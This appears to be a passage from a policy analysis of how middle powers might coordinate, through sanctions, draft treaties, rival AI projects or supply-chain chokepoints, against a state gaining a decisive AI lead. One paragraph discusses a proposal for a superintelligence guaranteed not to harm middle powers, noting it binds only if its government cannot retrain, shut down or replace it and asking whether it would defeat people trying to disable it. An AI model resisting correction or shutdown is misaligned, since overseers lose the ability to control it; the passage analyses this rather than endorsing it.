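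The United States also might not want to organise a coalition. It stopped donating arms to Ukraine in 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen. Gardels (2026), in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, interprets the meeting as a turn to a world of spheres of influence, in which each great power leaves the others' regions alone. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), found the summit chilling but noted that the three men agreed on nothing significant. A president who accepted a Chinese sphere in Asia might still try to stop China from outgrowing the United States, because the effects of a lead in AI would not be limited to one region. But other governments would have to guess whether he would, and in the joining game that doubt lowers p, the chance they assign to enough others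 joining.

### If the United States led

The United States was the organiser in every earlier case that had a clear one. If it were the country pulling ahead in AI, another state would have to recruit the coalition, and each candidate has an obvious weakness. China has the motive and the money, but American allies would have to leave their protector for a state that many of them trust less. The EU's economy is large enough, but any of its 27 members can block sanctions. Canada has been unusually active since the June ban, but its economy is only about a tenth the size of the EU's.

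Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some technological independence by acting together. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) points out that they would first have to work out how to cooperate. Rachman is more doubtful. He thinks smaller nations already depend dangerously on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence.

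Their responses to the US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 show how hard it can be to keep such states together. The law's subsidies favoured electric cars assembled in North America. According to Quah, South Korea sought a joint front with Japan and the EU against this, but it also lobbied Washington to let Korean cars qualify through a loophole. Indonesia asked for a share of the subsidies. Australia increased its financing for critical minerals to take advantage of the demand the law created. Each government could hope to gain more from its own arrangement than from a long joint dispute.

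A leader can exploit this by rewarding states that stay out. If it gives each of them a benefit g, such as guaranteed access to its AI, whether or not the coalition succeeds, a government joins only if p × b − (1 − p) × c > g, or p > (c + g)/(b + c). With b = 4 and c = 6, a government that gets nothing for staying out needs the chance of success to be more than 60 percent. If g = 2, it needs more than 80 percent, and if g = 4, it never joins. The United States used side payments to bring states into a coalition in 1990, and it could use them to keep states out of this one.

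Washington could also punish governments that joined. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded a week after the June ban, the Carnegie fellow expects that Washington could respond to a rival AI project with tariffs, cuts to intelligence sharing or pressure over Ukraine. These threats have nothing to do with AI, and he sees no clever AI policy that would deal with them. A government that relies on American missiles would therefore have to weigh its air defences against its access to computing power.

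### An agreement to deter superintelligence

The most ambitious plan for acting without a superpower is a draft agreement from late 2025, under which middle powers would try to stop any country from developing superintelligence. Its drafters want to avoid what they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper from the same group, explains why this is a poor bet. The superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. If the chances of these were 50, 70 and 80 percent, the chance of all three would be only 28 percent. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

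Under the draft, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. The draft ties each measure to a red line agreed in advance, so that all members act together and share the retaliation. For inspections, members would adopt separate rules, such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a ready-made treaty text from MIRI, an American research institute.

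The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This rule is sensible in the joining game because if too few states sign, none of them has to impose sanctions, so c, what a state loses by having signed, is small. With b = 2 and c = 0.1, a government needs only a 5 percent chance that enough others will sign. But this works only if the superpowers leave early signatories alone. If Washington threatens each one separately, c rises again.

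The population requirement is the harder of the two to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia produce well over 20 percent of world output but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan. India, Indonesia and Brazil did not join the sanctions on Russia in 2022, which would have required far less of them than isolating the United States or China.

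Readers of the proposal raised two other objections. One was that if American or Chinese leaders believed they were two to five years from superintelligence, they would accept enormous economic losses for a decisive advantage. Amadori, one of the drafters, called this reasonable and said it was why the draft includes the right of self-defence. He thought economic measures might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared military deterrence. Those preparations would make joining far more dangerous than joining any of the earlier sanctions coalitions.

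The second objection was that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. Amadori conceded that the first version did not address this. He suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the real protection would be leaders who feared superintelligence too much to be tempted by any American offer.

Few leaders seem to hold that view. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from a June 2026 workshop, finds that debates in many middle powers centre on dependence, market concentration and political subordination. Rogue AI and other catastrophic risks seem more remote to these countries. A government with those priorities would be easier to satisfy with a promise of access.

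The draft is strong on advance planning because it settles the red lines and penalties before a crisis. Its automatic escalation would also avoid repeated votes that a holdout could block. But it lacks an organiser and money for reluctant members, and its later stages would impose heavier burdens on members than governments have accepted in any recent coalition outside a war.

### Building a rival model or bargaining for access

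Middle powers could also build their own advanced model. Leicht puts the price at about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months of delay. Ideally, he would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, but he would start with Canada and as much of Europe as would join. The price works out to $125 billion a year, somewhat more than all donors together gave Ukraine annually from 2022 to 2024. The likely members could afford it, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay for a speculative project with no obvious customers.

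The project would also need American help to begin. Leicht estimates that it would use about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and Washington could block their sale. Engineers would be much slower without American coding agents, the AI programs that now write much of the software at leading companies. Leicht thinks middle powers would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips in return. He does not expect them to do so, and prefers that they supply American companies with data centres and components in exchange for access.

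Forethought, the organisation where Davidson works, has published a similar plan. Its starting point is that either the United States or China might win the AI race, so Washington needs allies. The plan is for middle powers to help Washington in return for continued access to the best AI. That access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, expertise and other things that are mostly outside the United States. To make the bargain credible, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington cuts them off. They might also demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise.

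If this failed, middle powers would instead demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to crush them. By the plan's own account, this guarantee would bind only if the American government could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, which amounts to handing over power permanently. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the guarantee, since they would have to judge whether the AI would win against people trying to disable it. Middle powers would have less to offer in return the longer they waited to ask.

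Under Forethought's approach, states bandwagon with the leader on conditions, and they need a coalition against it only if it breaks the bargain. Several suppliers would then have to turn to China together, and this threat is more believable from some than from others. Some of the states that could hurt the United States most would also lose the most by doing so. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could hardly side with the country that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection from China and North Korea.

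*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that the right strategy depends on two uncertainties: how fast the best AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Combining them gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, the closest of the four to AI-driven divergence, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the reason and the ability to restrict access. If cheap models stayed nearly as good as the best, a cut-off would do little harm and there would be less reason to form a coalition.

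The Carnegie article recommends finding a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. A chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. It would also suit a fast coalition, because a handful of governments could use it by refusing export licences. But Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use or threaten this leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on what would justify using it, and then act together. The Dutch could do little alone if other suppliers kept selling and Washington retaliated against them.

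Other advice favours alternatives to a coalition. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out four options: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent option for many middle powers. If many governments aligned this way before a shock, few would be free to join a coalition after it.

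### Crises that threaten everyone

An AI shock could also produce a coalition that includes the leading state, rather than one against it. An accident or a terrorist attack might frighten every government into cooperating against a common danger. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, another Chatham House paper, argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only after such a crisis.

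They blame the present deadlock on the interests of those involved. The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models and training. Middle powers want access more than rules. The UN and other international bodies cannot enforce decisions, and regulators have little money compared with the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while forecasters expected large cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026. Governments also disagree about basic facts. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation, forcing faster decisions and weakening those who would normally block them.

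Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and economists understood how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. Governments then made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in rules that also affected them.

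The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked users' files and demanded a ransom, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering an internet domain name. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks as a result, and the attack helped clarify which targets governments consider off limits. But it led to few new international rules, because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure for making them.

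COVID-19 was far deadlier, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and perhaps 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments mostly responded separately. They argued about the virus's origin, competed for vaccines and gave the World Health Organization no enforcement power. The pandemic agreement they later adopted leaves important commitments non-binding. The scale of the harm does not determine whether a crisis leads to lasting cooperation.

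Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to four factors:

- how people frame the incident, and whether they see it as a collective threat;
- whether somebody has the recognised authority to act quickly;
- whether existing institutions can turn decisions into action;
- whether the main players' interests align well enough for reforms to last.

The cases were chosen to show different kinds of response, so the comparison cannot establish how often responses to a crisis with all four factors would succeed. Still, the second and third factors resemble the organiser and the earlier plans that helped coalitions form quickly.

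The paper mainly advises governments to draft treaties before they are needed. Its model is an American-led proposal to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The text was ready years before governments had the will to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft on AI should fix the main obligations, let governments choose the parts that fit the crisis and rely on existing enforcement bodies. It should also include red lines that trigger specific procedures, such as reporting a threat when AI helps someone design a biological weapon. Governments should also give their AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis, set up hotlines and fund the means to shut down dangerous models. Wilkinson and colleagues call the approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything went wrong.

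They also think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally. A widening lead in AI would almost by definition not do so, because one country gains while the others fall behind. Blame can help a coalition form, since states must first identify an opponent, but it can also hinder wider cooperation, as arguments about who was at fault did over COVID-19. A leak of a dangerous model from an American company might therefore help produce neither a coalition nor lasting rules, if half the world treated it as an accident and the other half as an American offence.

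The leading countries' role also differs. MIRI's proposed treaty centers on a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. An essay reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise calls for a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by those two. Leicht objects that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States, which has staked its strategy on advanced AI, and give China time to catch up in chipmaking. Middle powers could help, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, by offering neutral places to negotiate and using their control over parts of the supply chain, but they could not replace the United States or China.

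Governments would therefore need a separate draft for each purpose. A treaty to limit dangerous training works only if Washington and Beijing both admit inspectors. A plan to withhold chipmaking machines from a country that abuses its lead does not need that country's consent, but someone has to stop suppliers from making their own deals with it.
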